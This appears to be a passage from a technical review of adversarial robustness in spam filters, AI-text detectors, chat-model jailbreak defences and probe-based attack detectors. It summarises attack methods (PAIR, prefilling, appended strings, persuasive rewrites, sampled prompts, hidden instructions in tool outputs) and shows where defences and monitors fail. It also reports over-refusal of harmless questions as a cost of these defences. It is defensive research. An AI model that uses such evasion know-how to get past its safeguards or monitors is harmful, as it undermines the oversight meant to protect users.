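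Training doesn't seem to require a very powerful attacker. When Li and colleagues limited their attacker to the fewest queries they tried, paraphrases succeeded only 10.8% of the time, down from 70.6% with no defence. The choice of base model had a larger effect. After the same training, paraphrases got past one detector 1.7% of the time and another, much smaller one 43.4% of the time.

I would want to see the false-alarm rate on human writing before relying on these numbers. Attack success counts only AI texts that pass as human, so a detector that calls nearly everything AI-written would look very robust. Training against an attacker that disguises only AI text can also shift the threshold so that the detector flags more human writing. The method's own attacker still succeeded 46% of the time, so the detector had weaknesses despite the low average.

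### Why some edits carry over

A simple approximation explains much of this pattern. Suppose an edit moves the model's internal representation of a text by $\delta$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the score with respect to that representation. The score then changes by about $g\cdot\delta$. Training on family $A$ teaches the model to make $g\cdot\delta_A$ close to zero for the edits in that family. An edit from family $B$ can be split into a part along the directions that $A$'s edits take and a remainder:

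$$\delta_B=\delta_B^{\parallel}+\delta_B^{\perp},\qquad g\cdot\delta_B\approx g\cdot\delta_B^{\perp}$$

Protection carries over when the remainder is small or the model ignores it. (Real edits are too large for this to be exact, and training changes the representation as well as $g$.)

If a spammer inserts, deletes or swaps letters in the word "free", a familiar token breaks into unusual Latin-letter fragments. A filter can handle all three edits if it learns to rely on the rest of the message when such fragments appear. A Cyrillic letter also breaks up the word, but into fragments that rarely or never appear in an English filter's training data. An inserted sentence leaves "free" intact and adds new tokens elsewhere, so learning to handle fragments doesn't help.

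Whether two edits are similar also depends on how the model splits text into tokens. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* tested three older filters that count words. Each filter caught the same share of spam whether the edit was invisible characters, look-alike letters or reversed display order: 13.3%, 7.1% and 6.6% for the three filters. This is presumably because a word altered in any of these ways is missing from their vocabulary. BERT splits words into pieces, and it scored 94.9%, 41.3% and 86.5% on the same three edits. Its tokeniser normally deletes invisible formatting characters before splitting the text, so training on them may have taught the filter little about look-alike letters.

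A related explanation, from *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025), is that most defences cover attacks on only one level of text, such as characters, words or sentences. The detectors trained on fixed edits and fixed paraphrases fit this explanation well. The detector trained with an adapting attacker doesn't, because training against token replacement also protected it against whole-sentence paraphrase. This may be because AI-written text carries weak signs of its origin throughout. If the attacker keeps removing the tokens the detector relies on most, the detector has to learn to use the others, and some of those may survive a paraphrase.

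### Can defences against different edits conflict?

Training on one family of edits can do nothing to protect against another. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) also proved, in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, that for some problems, protection against one kind of change rules out protection against another.

Their example has two equally common classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. Each input has one strong clue, $x_0$, which equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. It also has $d$ weak clues, each normally distributed with mean $y\eta$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta$ is small. One attacker can change every clue by up to $2\eta$. The other can make changes whose sizes add up to at most 2, which is enough to reverse the strong clue.

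Suppose the first attacker takes a positive input and lowers every weak clue by $2\eta$. The weak clues are now centred on $-\eta$, while the strong clue is still $+1$ with probability $p$. Now suppose the second attacker takes a negative input and reverses its strong clue. The weak clues are already centred on $-\eta$, and the strong clue becomes $+1$ with probability $p$. The attacked inputs now have exactly the same distribution but opposite labels, so any classifier that gets more of one group right gets more of the other wrong. The same thing happens with the signs reversed, which gives

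$$\frac{\text{acc}_1+\text{acc}_2}{2}\;\le\;\frac{1}{2}$$

where $\text{acc}_1$ and $\text{acc}_2$ are the accuracies under the two attacks.

Each attack is easy to resist on its own. Let $d=10{,}000$, $\eta=0.05$ and $p=0.95$. A classifier that adds up the weak clues is almost always right on clean inputs. It is also almost always right under the second attack, which can change a total of about 500 by only 2, but it is almost always wrong under the first. A classifier that uses only the strong clue is right 95% of the time under the first attack and never right under the second.

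One spam filter could rely on a single decisive phrase, and another on many slight features of style. Lightly rewording the whole message would defeat the style-based filter but might leave the phrase in place for the other filter to detect. Misspelling the phrase would defeat only the phrase-based filter.

The impossibility result doesn't apply to text when every permitted edit leaves the correct label clear to a reader. The proof needs the two attacks to produce identical inputs with opposite correct labels, and such edits can't do that. A classifier that judged as well as the reader would resist all of the attacks. Identical inputs can still have opposite labels if an edited text inherits a label that is no longer correct. For example, changing "dissatisfied" to "satisfied" can make a negative review identical to a genuine positive one. If the edited review is still labelled negative,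 no model can match both labels.

A real model has limited capacity and data, so it can face a trade-off even if a perfect reader wouldn't. Tramèr and Boneh found such trade-offs on images, where no model they trained against several kinds of change was as robust to each kind as a model trained on that kind alone.

### Training on several attack families at once

The results for text are more encouraging. The combined training in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* perturbs the embeddings of every text and applies one randomly chosen attack to each (simple edits, gradient-chosen swaps or inserted content). For reward models, this matched or beat the specialised training on each attack in the earlier table. Retrievers also resisted both kinds of edit slightly better than the specialised versions, and were almost level on inserted sentences (10.4% against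 10.2%). Only rerankers did noticeably worse. Gradient-chosen swaps needed an average of 151 edits after combined training, compared with 178 after training on those swaps alone.

On ordinary inputs, the combined training slightly improved the average performance of retrievers and rerankers, and lowered that of reward models only slightly, from 63.3% to 62.9%.

In the SMS results, training on more kinds of edit may have slightly weakened protection against one of them. The filter trained on all nine edits caught 94.6% of spam with invisible characters, while the filter trained on two caught 98.7%. That difference is about 12 messages and could come from chance in training. It is also much smaller than the gain on look-alike letters, where the nine-edit filter caught 99.5% of spam and the two-edit filter caught 79.7%.

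Models trained against several kinds of edit still need to be tested on attacks left out of training. None of the scoring models were trained on swaps suggested by a language model. After combined training, this attack needed about 30% more edits to succeed against retrievers and rerankers, and 71% more against reward models, but it still succeeded at least 92% of the time.

Reward models can also face attacks that nobody designed, because a chat model trained with one will exploit any answer style that earns an undeservedly high score. The researchers trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B with ordinary and adversarially trained reward models, then had another language model compare the results. It preferred the chat models trained with the robust reward models in about 46% of comparisons and the others in 39% to 43%, with the rest tied. The advantage held even when the robust reward model was slightly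 worse at ordinary scoring, so it probably came from that model being harder to exploit. The gain is modest, but it came against behaviour very different from the typos and inserted sentences used in training.

Averages over many attacks can hide the one that matters. Chai and colleagues therefore separate a detector's average performance from its worst:

$$\text{Acc}(D)=\mathbb{E}_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\,P(D,a),\qquad \text{Gen}(D)=\min_{a\in\mathcal{A}}P(D,a)$$

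Here $P(D,a)$ is the performance of detector $D$ under attack $a$, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of all attacks. The SMS filter trained on two edits averages 95% over the seven held-out edits, but its worst score is 79.7%. An attacker who can try several disguises will soon find the one that works best. Nobody can calculate the true minimum because $\mathcal{A}$ includes attacks that don't exist yet, so any measured minimum is an upper limit on the true one.

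Chai and colleagues try to avoid listing attack families. They ask a language model to rephrase each incoming text several times, run the detector on every version and combine the scores. Suppose a disguised insult gets a harmfulness score of 0.1 and four rephrasings get 0.8 each. The plain average is 0.66, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would catch it. The method needs a language model to process every incoming text, and it fails if the rephrasing softens the insult while removing the disguise.

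Another partial remedy is the SMS researchers' group of three detectors, which includes the filter trained on two edits. The group caught 88.6% of spam with look-alike letters, compared with 79.7% for that filter alone, but it also raised more false alarms. The gain might shrink if spammers tested their messages on similar filters first. Chai and colleagues cite an experiment in which attacks designed to fool one text classifier also fooled two others, of different designs, 85% and 90% of the time.

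## Do chat models trained on some jailbreaks resist new ones?

A chat model has to refuse harmful requests however someone words them, but its training can include only a few kinds of jailbreak.

### What the training rewards

The attack $\delta$ usually targets one harmful answer $\hat{y}$, such as one that starts by agreeing to the request. Training makes $\hat{y}$ less likely and a refusal $y$ more likely. Making refusal more likely matters because, as *MixAT* (2025) points out, there are countless harmful answers, and making one unlikely leaves the others possible.

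The push away from $\hat{y}$ has no natural end, because the logarithm of a probability can keep falling after the answer has become practically impossible. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore cut the gradient to a thousandth of its strength once a term passes a set value. They also tested a loss that aims for a fixed margin:

$$\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2,\qquad h=\log\frac{f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}{f_{0}(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{f_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta)}{f_{0}(\hat{y}\mid x)}$$

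Here $f_0$ is the model before training, and $h$ measures how far training has shifted the odds toward refusal. Training stops increasing $h$ when it reaches $1/2\beta$.

To preserve ordinary behaviour, most methods also train the model on everyday conversations or penalise the KL divergence between its outputs on those conversations before and after training. The fixed-margin loss needs neither, because the comparison with $f_0$ already limits how much training changes the model.

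### Four defences

Continuous adversarial training searches for $\delta$ among the embeddings of the prompt. Xhonneux and colleagues use ten gradient steps, or 20 passes through the model, for each attack. R2D2, an earlier method that trains on real appended strings, needs 2,570 passes per attack and about 300 times as much computation overall. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained the small model Gemma with the fixed-margin loss but no perturbations, robustness didn't improve. Across the models they compared, the loss under perturbed embeddings had a correlation of 0.99 with the loss under appended strings, although the reported p-value is consistent with a sample of only four models. Protection against rewording was less consistent. PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting a request in response to the target's answers, still often succeeded against two of the five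 models trained with the ordinary-conversation term.

Latent adversarial training perturbs activations deeper in the network, where the model represents text more abstractly. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, perturbed four layers at once, changing only the prompt's activations. On Llama 3 8B, combining this with embedding perturbations cut the success rate of prefilling, in which the attacker writes the start of the model's answer, from 49% to 7%, and that of PAIR from 9% to 3%. Training on the same refusals without perturbations lowered the success rate of prefilling to 14% but raised that of PAIR to 14%. The true rates may be lower, since the researchers estimate that in some cases most of the successes their automated judge reported were false positives.

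Circuit breakers, from Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, are an alternative to adversarial training, because they involve no search for attacks. The method compares the original model's internal representation $h_0$ of a text with the new model's representation $h$, for harmful texts $x_s$ and ordinary texts $x_r$:

$$c_s\max\big(0,\cos(h_0(x_s),h(x_s))\big)+c_r\,\lVert h_0(x_r)-h(x_r)\rVert_2$$

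The first term is zero once the new representation of a harmful text is at right angles to the old one. This change should disrupt a harmful answer whatever prompt led to it. The second term keeps the representations of ordinary texts where they were, and $c_s$ and $c_r$ set the balance between the two terms. On Llama 3 8B, the average attack success rate over ten tests fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, although the model had trained on none of the attacks. The training data still needs to cover a range of harmful topics, rather than a range of prompts, because models trained on one category of harm did best on similar categories. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) later broke these models every time with a modified embedding attack, which can't be typed as text, and concluded that the original robustness claims might be too high.

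*MixAT* combines real rewrites with embedding perturbations. Before training, a program rewrites each harmful request using standard persuasion techniques. During training, the search for a perturbation starts from a rewrite in some batches and from the plain request in others. If $\mathcal{R}(x)$ is the set of rewrites of $x$, the rewritten batches use the permitted set

$$\{x'+\delta:\;x'\in\mathcal{R}(x),\;\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon\}$$

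This moves the gradient search, which can explore only a small region, to a part of the space where jailbreaks are more common. The table compares this training with other kinds on Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model. "Any attack" is the share of harmful requests for which at least one of the study's attacks worked, including attacks not shown in the table. The last column is the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding questions from the XSTest collection that the model answered.

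| Training | Persuasive rewrites | PAIR | Appended strings | Human-written jailbreaks | Any attack | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85.0% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Appended strings (R2D2) | 65.0% | 7.5% | 0% | 45.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 40.0% | 42.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| Rewrites | 2.5% | 15.0% | 55.0% | 57.5% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
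| Rewrites and perturbations in separate batches | 2.5% | 15.0% | 10.0% | 2.5% | 22.5% | 47.2% |
| Perturbed rewrites (*MixAT*) | 0% | 0% | 12.5% | 5.0% | 15.0% | 74.0% |

Training on rewrites alone let through more than half of the appended strings and human-written jailbreaks. Training on perturbed embeddings stopped nearly all of those but failed against 40% of the rewrites. Combining the two methods protected against all three kinds of attack, including human-written jailbreaks that the model had never trained on. The rates move in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests a test of 40 requests. The 7.5-point difference between the last two rows in the "any attack" column would then be three requests. Adding appended strings to the *MixAT* training lowered the "any attack" rate to 7.5% but took eight times the computation.

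The ranking of two models against the same attack can also reverse between studies. In tests on Zephyr by Xhonneux and colleagues, PAIR succeeded 10% of the time against the model trained on perturbed embeddings and 40% of the time against R2D2. In the table, which uses published versions of both models, the rates are 42.5% and 7.5%. One possible cause is the chat template, the standard markers that separate the user's words from the model's. Xhonneux and colleagues found that R2D2's robustness depended heavily on whether they used the template.

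### Why perturbed embeddings help against typed attacks

Perturbed embeddings don't correspond to words, so it isn't obvious why training on them should stop attacks made of words. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, proved a result for a much simpler transformer doing in-context learning, which means working out a task from examples in the prompt. The prompt contains $N$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with an output $y_i=w\cdot x_i$, followed by one input whose output the model must predict. The model first multiplies every input by an embedding matrix $W$.

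Training perturbs the embedded inputs $Wx_i$ by up to $\varepsilon$. The test attacker can't reach the embeddings but can change the last $M$ inputs by up to $\rho$ each, much as a jailbreaker adds a string to the end of a prompt. Under this attack, the trained model's expected error is at most

$$O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+O(1)$$

where the singular values $\sigma_i$ measure how much $W$ stretches its inputs in different directions. Larger perturbations in training make the first term smaller, even though the test attack is of a different kind.

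A one-dimensional case explains why. Suppose the inputs are single numbers with variance 1, $W$ multiplies them by $\sigma$, and there are many examples. Fu and Wang's solution then predicts the correct output multiplied by

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\varepsilon^2}$$

With $\sigma=1$ and $\varepsilon=1$, this factor is one half, so tampering with the examples moves the prediction only half as far as it would without adversarial training. However, the clean predictions are also half of what they should be. As $\varepsilon$ grows, the model approaches one that always predicts zero, which is useless even though no attack can change its predictions. This loss of accuracy isn't visible in the bound because the constant $O(1)$ includes it.

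The proof covers small numerical changes to a linear model, so it is at best an analogy for chat models. It fits the evidence that perturbed embeddings protect against appended strings, but it doesn't cover completely reworded requests.

The bound also suggests that a model is more robust when its singular values are similar in size, so Fu and Wang added a penalty for differences between these values. The results on six chat models were mixed. Fu and Wang scored answer quality by how often another language model preferred a chat model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model. The penalty raised Vicuna's score after adversarial training from 37% to 65% but made the model slightly less robust. It lowered Llama 3.1's score from 46% to 30%, with little change in robustness overall.

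### Prompts that work on many models

Hu and colleagues argue that earlier defences concentrate on the wrong weaknesses. A string of gibberish tuned to one model exploits a quirk of that model and often fails on others. Harmful requests written as natural text, such as those in the past tense or in a language that is rare in the training data, could work on many models, because models learn from largely the same text. To separate the two kinds of prompt, they compare how likely a prompt is to come before a harmful answer in natural language, $\tilde{q}(x)$, with the same likelihood under a particular model, $\tilde{p}_\theta(x)$. They call a prompt "data-specific" if $\tilde{q}(x)$ is high, and "model-specific" if $\tilde{p}_\theta(x)$ is much higher than $\tilde{q}(x)$.

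The generator that the researchers used to work backwards from harmful answers is a diffusion language model. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, which suits it to predicting an answer from a prompt. A diffusion model learns to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text, so it can keep an answer fixed and fill in the prompt before it. By Bayes' rule,

$$q(x\mid y)\;\propto\;q(x)\,q(y\mid x)$$

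so the sampled prompts should be plausible as text and also likely to lead to the answer $y$. When the researchers tried prompts made for Llama 3 8B on five other models, the sampled ones worked more often than appended strings or random changes to the spelling.

Distributional adversarial training uses samples meant to cover the variety of natural requests, and embedding perturbations meant to cover weaknesses close to each sample.

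The bound of $2M\eta$, introduced earlier with the experiments on the number of prompts, comes from comparing the real prompts behind an answer with the sampled ones. If the robust loss $\ell$ never exceeds $M$ in size, then for each answer $y$

$$\Big|\sum_x \ell(x,y)\big(q(x\mid y)-p(x\mid y)\big)\Big|\;\le\;M\sum_x\big|q(x\mid y)-p(x\mid y)\big|\;=\;2M\,\text{TV}$$

where $p$ is the diffusion model's distribution and TV is the total variation distance between the two. Averaging over harmful answers gives the bound, provided that training draws those answers in their natural proportions. The proof also needs a finite $M$. Hu and colleagues note that clipping the loss would guarantee one, but they removed the loss thresholds from their own training because robustness improved without them. $M$ could then be so large that the bound guarantees very little.

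The tests used Llama 3 8B and 100 harmful behaviours. The "repeated requests" attack sends the plain request 1,000 times and samples a fresh answer each time. The "sampled prompts" attack tries 1,024 prompts from a diffusion model. An attack succeeds on a behaviour if at least one attempt succeeds.

| Defence | Appended strings | PAIR | Random spelling changes | Repeated requests | Sampled prompts | Any attack | Harmless questions answered |
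|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Continuous adversarial training | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Latent adversarial training | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 13% | 92% | 94% | 67.2% |
| *MixAT* with appended strings | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Sampled prompts, no perturbations | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
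| Distributional adversarial training | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

Most attacks rarely succeeded against the earlier defences, but between 77% and 94% of behaviours could be elicited by at least one attack, almost always the sampled prompts. This is strong evidence that robustness to some attacks does not transfer broadly to others. *MixAT* reported that at least one attack from its own set succeeded on fewer than 20% of behaviours, but adding one unfamiliar attack raised that rate to 77%.

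The new method's 36% isn't comparable evidence of success on new jailbreaks, because its training prompts came from the same sampling technique, though for different behaviours. Without the sampled prompts, its advantage disappears. Adding up the rates for the other four attacks shows that any of them succeeded on at most 10% of behaviours for *MixAT*. For the new method, the share is between 8% and 18%.

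Training on sampled prompts without perturbing the embeddings protected well against sampled prompts and halved the success rate of appended strings, but random spelling changes still succeeded 88% of the time. Adding the perturbations cut that rate almost to zero. On a second model, Qwen2.5 14B, the new method also did better than continuous adversarial training against PAIR (0% against 14%), so training on sampled prompts may carry over to some other forms of rewording. The "any attack" rate on this model was 18%, against 75% for *MixAT* and 93% for continuous adversarial training.

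Some of the sampled prompts' successes may be false alarms. One flagged answer out of 1,024 counts as a success, and the judge was StrongREJECT, whose flags people often rejected in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. The repeated requests and spelling changes also had 1,000 attempts each but almost never succeeded against most of the trained models, so the judge rarely flags plain refusals. It could still flag a harmless answer to a sampled prompt that had drifted away from the harmful request.

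### The cost in refused harmless requests

Nearly all of these defences make chat models refuse more harmless questions. XSTest includes questions such as "How do I shoot a goal in football?", in which a dangerous-sounding word has an innocent meaning. In Hu and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 8B answered 66.0% of these questions before training with their method and 46.4% after. Qwen2.5 14B fell from 74.8% to 46.4%. The 67.2% for circuit breakers isn't a fair comparison, because Zou and colleagues had included XSTest in the training data.

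The size of the loss depends on how researchers score the answers. *MixAT* reports that Llama 3 8B scores 98.0% on XSTest when undefended and 48.4% after continuous adversarial training, a loss of about 50 points. The other study reports nearly the same score for models with that kind of training, but its score for the undefended model is 32 points lower, so it measures a loss of about 20 points.

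These defences cause far fewer extra refusals when requests look less suspicious. With circuit breakers, Llama 3 refused 6.2% of real users' prompts from WildChat, up from 2.2%. Sheshadri and colleagues' version of Llama 3 complied with 99.8% of harmless requests that GPT-4 had written in the style of the harmful ones. Someone who asks about medicines or computer security might still be refused regularly, though many people would never notice a problem.

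Embedding perturbations may cause much of the over-refusal. In the *MixAT* experiments, Llama 3 8B answered 84.4% of the XSTest questions after training on rewrites alone, but only 40.0% when perturbations were added to the rewrites. A harmless question that shares most of its words with a harmful request has similar embeddings, so a perturbation large enough to cover many attacks may also reach the harmless question, and training then teaches the model to refuse it. This resembles the labelling error that occurs when a word swap reverses a review's meaning but the review keeps its old label. Perturbations can't be the only cause, because Zephyr answered just 33.6% of the questions after training with R2D2, which uses real appended strings.

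Refusal rates also don't show whether a model's answers have got worse. Fu and Wang found that continuous adversarial training lowered Mistral's answer-quality score from 91% to 16%, and Qwen2.5's from 91% to 77%. A model can still score well on standard multiple-choice knowledge tests after becoming a poor chat assistant because, as Xhonneux and colleagues point out, these tests usually leave out the chat template.

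Hu and colleagues adjusted the trade-off between resistance and helpfulness by varying the weight on ordinary behaviour and the number of attack steps. Their method resisted sampled prompts better than earlier methods at every level of helpfulness they tried, but this comparison again used the attack most like the method's training data.

### Robustness from plain harmful requests

The strongest evidence that a model can resist jailbreaks it has never seen comes from a defence that needs no jailbreaks at all. Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*, leave the model's weights unchanged and adjust some of its attention heads, the parts of each layer that gather information from other tokens. The defence picks 20% of the heads and multiplies the output of each by

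$$\alpha=\exp\!\Big[\ln 5\cdot\tanh\!\Big(\frac{q\cdot w}{\sqrt{d}}+b\Big)\Big]$$

Here $q$ is a vector of length $d$ that the head computes from the current token, and $w$ and $b$ are learned. The factor lies between one fifth and five, so the defence can scale a head down or up as it reads the prompt. It simultaneously learns which heads to adjust and by how much.

One version of the defence used only 30 training requests: 15 plain harmful ones, paired with refusals in the model's own style, and 15 harmless ones. Across five chat models and nine kinds of test prompt, it increased the share of harmful prompts rejected from about 71% to 96.4%. On the eight kinds of prompt left out of training, the average rose from about 69% to 96%. Adding human-written jailbreaks and appended strings to the training data raised the overall rate only to 96.6%. The defended models wrongly refused 10.3% of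 the XSTest questions, up from 8.6%.

This differs from adversarial training because the training data contained no attacked inputs and the method never searched for the worst change to a prompt. It also changes far less of the model, with only about 10,000 learned numbers. That restriction seems to help the model keep answering ordinary prompts. In the main experiment, which used 30 examples including some jailbreaks, a model with all its weights fine-tuned rejected 96.1% of harmful prompts but gave helpful answers to only 25% of ordinary ones, compared with 98% for *AttentionSwitch*.

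A likely explanation is that the models could already refuse harmful requests. Before any defence, they rejected about 90% of plain ones on average. Many jailbreaks work by preventing that refusal from starting, so strengthening it could help against several attacks at once. The evidence from other training without attacks is mixed. It did not make Xhonneux and colleagues' Gemma model more robust, while Sheshadri and colleagues saw large gains on Llama 3 against every attack except PAIR.

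The 96.4% also comes from prompts prepared in advance against the undefended models. When Obidov and colleagues ran new searches for appended strings and new PAIR attacks against the defended models, the rejection rate was 85.2%, compared with about 95% on prepared versions of the same two attacks. Without a defence, the models rejected 59%, so much of the protection survived, but DeepSeek's rejection rate for newly searched strings rose only from 58% to 71%. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke twelve recent defences with attacks designed for each one.

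The number of attempts also matters. Obidov and colleagues counted each prompt separately, while Hu and colleagues counted a behaviour as broken if any of roughly a thousand attempts worked. If each attempt had an independent 3.6% chance of success, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have a 52% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts at the same request tend to succeed or fail together, so the true figure would probably be lower, but the *AttentionSwitch* experiments didn't measure it.

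## Do attack detectors recognise attacks from sources they were not trained on?

Many services screen prompts with a separate detector instead of relying only on the chat model to refuse. Developers often report near-perfect scores for these detectors, but the scores depend heavily on how they split their data into training and test sets.

### Three ways to split the data

A random split shuffles all the examples and sets some aside for testing. The usual version is five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts and tests the detector on each part after training it on the other four. Researchers can also hold out every example of one attack type, such as instructions hidden in encoded text, or every example from one source dataset.

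| Split | What is new in the test | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Individual prompts | The detector recognises more prompts like those in its training data |
| By attack type | A way of attacking | It recognises an unfamiliar type of attack, often in text from the same authors or generator |
| By source dataset | Everything particular to one collection, such as its format and topics | It works on data that somebody else collected |

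Leave-one-dataset-out testing repeats the source split with each dataset held out in turn, so $K$ datasets require $K$ detectors, each trained on the other $K-1$. This is usually the most realistic of these tests, because a detector in use receives text that its developers didn't collect. But the cause of a failure can be unclear, since the held-out dataset may have both a new format and a new attack type. None of these splits includes an attacker who searches for the detector's weaknesses.

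### Holding out a whole dataset

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 public datasets into about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, instructions hidden in emails or tool outputs, and attempts to extract a password. Fomin recorded the last-layer activations of Llama 3.1 8B for each prompt and trained a probe (a small classifier) on those activations. Fomin used ordinary training on labelled attacks, without searching for prompts that fool the probe.

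The main measure was AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. It also has a simpler meaning. Pick one attack $x_a$ and one harmless prompt $x_h$ at random, and let $s$ be the detector's score. Then, leaving ties aside,

$$\text{AUC}=\Pr[s(x_a)>s(x_h)]$$

The probes were worse at recognising attacks from datasets they were not trained on. Their scores are AUCs, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The first probe scored 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation but 0.912 when tested on each dataset after training on the others. The share of pairs in which it ranked a non-attack above an attack therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Probes on three other models also got worse. The score fell from 0.999 to 0.920 for Gemma 3 27B, and from 0.998 to 0.845 and 0.829 for two small Qwen models.

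Some of this fall may come from how Fomin calculated the AUC. After two similar datasets were merged, 11 of the remaining 17 contained only attacks or only harmless prompts, so they had no individual AUC. Fomin therefore pooled the scores of 17 different detectors. If one detector tends to give higher scores than another, its harmless prompts can score above the other's attacks, even when each detector ranks its own prompts well. This can't happen within a single dataset. On the six unfamiliar datasets that contained both kinds of prompt, the AUC ranged from 0.655, which is rather poor, to 0.994, which is almost perfect.

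Six datasets came with official test sets, which allows a comparison of accuracy. The two columns use different samples from each dataset:

| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy after training on the same dataset | Accuracy with the dataset held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | Jailbreaks, hijacked instructions, harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | Password extraction | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | Jailbreaks, role-play, harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% |
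| Enron | Harmless emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| deepset | Injected instructions, harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | Manipulated context, harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The gaps range from 1 to 25 points. The deepset gap could be due to chance, because its test set has only 116 prompts. Mosscap was the main source of password-extraction attempts, so holding it out also removed nearly all examples of that attack type from the training data.

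Good results on a held-out dataset with one model didn't carry over to others either. The probe on Llama 3.1 8B caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a dataset of instructions hidden in tool outputs, but the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none. The probe on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters caught 29% or 65%, depending on the layer.

An AUC of 0.912 may overstate how useful a detector is, because it averages over false-positive rates that no service would accept. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested four detectors that read a model's internals and found cases where a detector had a high AUC but a low detection rate for a particular family of jailbreaks. Fomin's probe also looks weaker at low false-positive rates. It caught between 54% and 88% of attacks, depending on the category, when it wrongly flagged 3% of harmless prompts, but between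 12% and 46% when it wrongly flagged 0.4%.

### Recognising the dataset instead of the attack

A detector can do well in cross-validation by learning where prompts come from. Let $z$ be the source dataset of prompt $x$. Then

$$\Pr[\text{attack}\mid x]=\sum_z \Pr[z\mid x]\;\Pr[\text{attack}\mid x,z]$$

If a dataset contains only attacks, the last factor is 1 whatever the prompt contains, and if it contains only harmless text, the factor is 0. A detector can then label a prompt just by identifying its source. In Fomin's collection, choosing the more common label in each prompt's source dataset would give the right answer about 90% of the time. This method doesn't work for a dataset that the detector has never seen.

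The sources are certainly easy to tell apart. A classifier trained to name the dataset from the probe's own inputs, the raw activations, was right 89.1% of the time. With features from a sparse autoencoder it was right 96.6% of the time, when guessing among 18 datasets would give 5.6%. (A sparse autoencoder re-expresses a model's activations as a long list of features, few of them active at once, in the hope that each corresponds to one recognisable concept.)

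To check whether a detector uses such information, Fomin trained another probe on the autoencoder's features and measured how much its weights depended on single datasets. If $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ in the full detector and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight after training without dataset $i$, the retention of that feature is

$$r_j=\min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

A feature that reflects attacks in general should keep most of its weight whichever dataset is left out of training. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 lost more than half their weight when one of the datasets was left out. That count depends on the cut-off, and other reasonable choices give between 7 and 28. One feature was much more active on attacks than on harmless prompts, yet kept only 3% of its weight when the jayavibhav dataset was left out.

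This evidence doesn't prove that these shortcuts cause the gap, and the paper doesn't claim that they do. When Fomin removed the 14 features, the average AUC on held-out mixed datasets changed by only 0.001, though other features may carry the same information. Source alone also can't explain the losses on mixed datasets, where an example's source doesn't determine its label. The average gap on five of those datasets was 12.5 points. A detector may learn the habits of the people or programs that wrote each dataset's attacks, which would cause the same failure on a new dataset.

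Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, got more direct evidence by rewriting prompts. They trained probes on seven chat models, using one harmful dataset and one harmless dataset each time. The probes were right more than 98% of the time on new prompts from the same datasets, but caught only 0% to 43% of the harmful requests in two other datasets. A simple classifier that counts words and short phrases was almost as accurate on the familiar datasets, mostly above 95%.

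The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content with something harmless while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes on three of the models still flagged between 63% and 92% of these sentences as harmful. After GPT-4o had also reworded the sentences, the probes labelled 83% to 100% of them as harmless. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned the phrasing of harmful requests. But a probe that labels any unfamiliar phrasing as harmless would give the same result. Rewording the harmful originals too would show which explanation is right. In either case, the probe isn't detecting harm. The chat models themselves could recognise harm when asked directly, and three of them labelled at least 96.5% of the prompts correctly.

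Training on more datasets helps, at least when some of them resemble the test data. Wang and colleagues trained each probe on one harmful dataset, and their probes caught 15% or 42% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, depending on which dataset they used. Fomin's probe, on the same Llama model, was trained on every other dataset in the collection and caught 91%. Much of that probably came from HarmBench, another set of plain harmful requests. When Fomin left both AdvBench and HarmBench out of training, average accuracy on the two fell from 71% to 45%.

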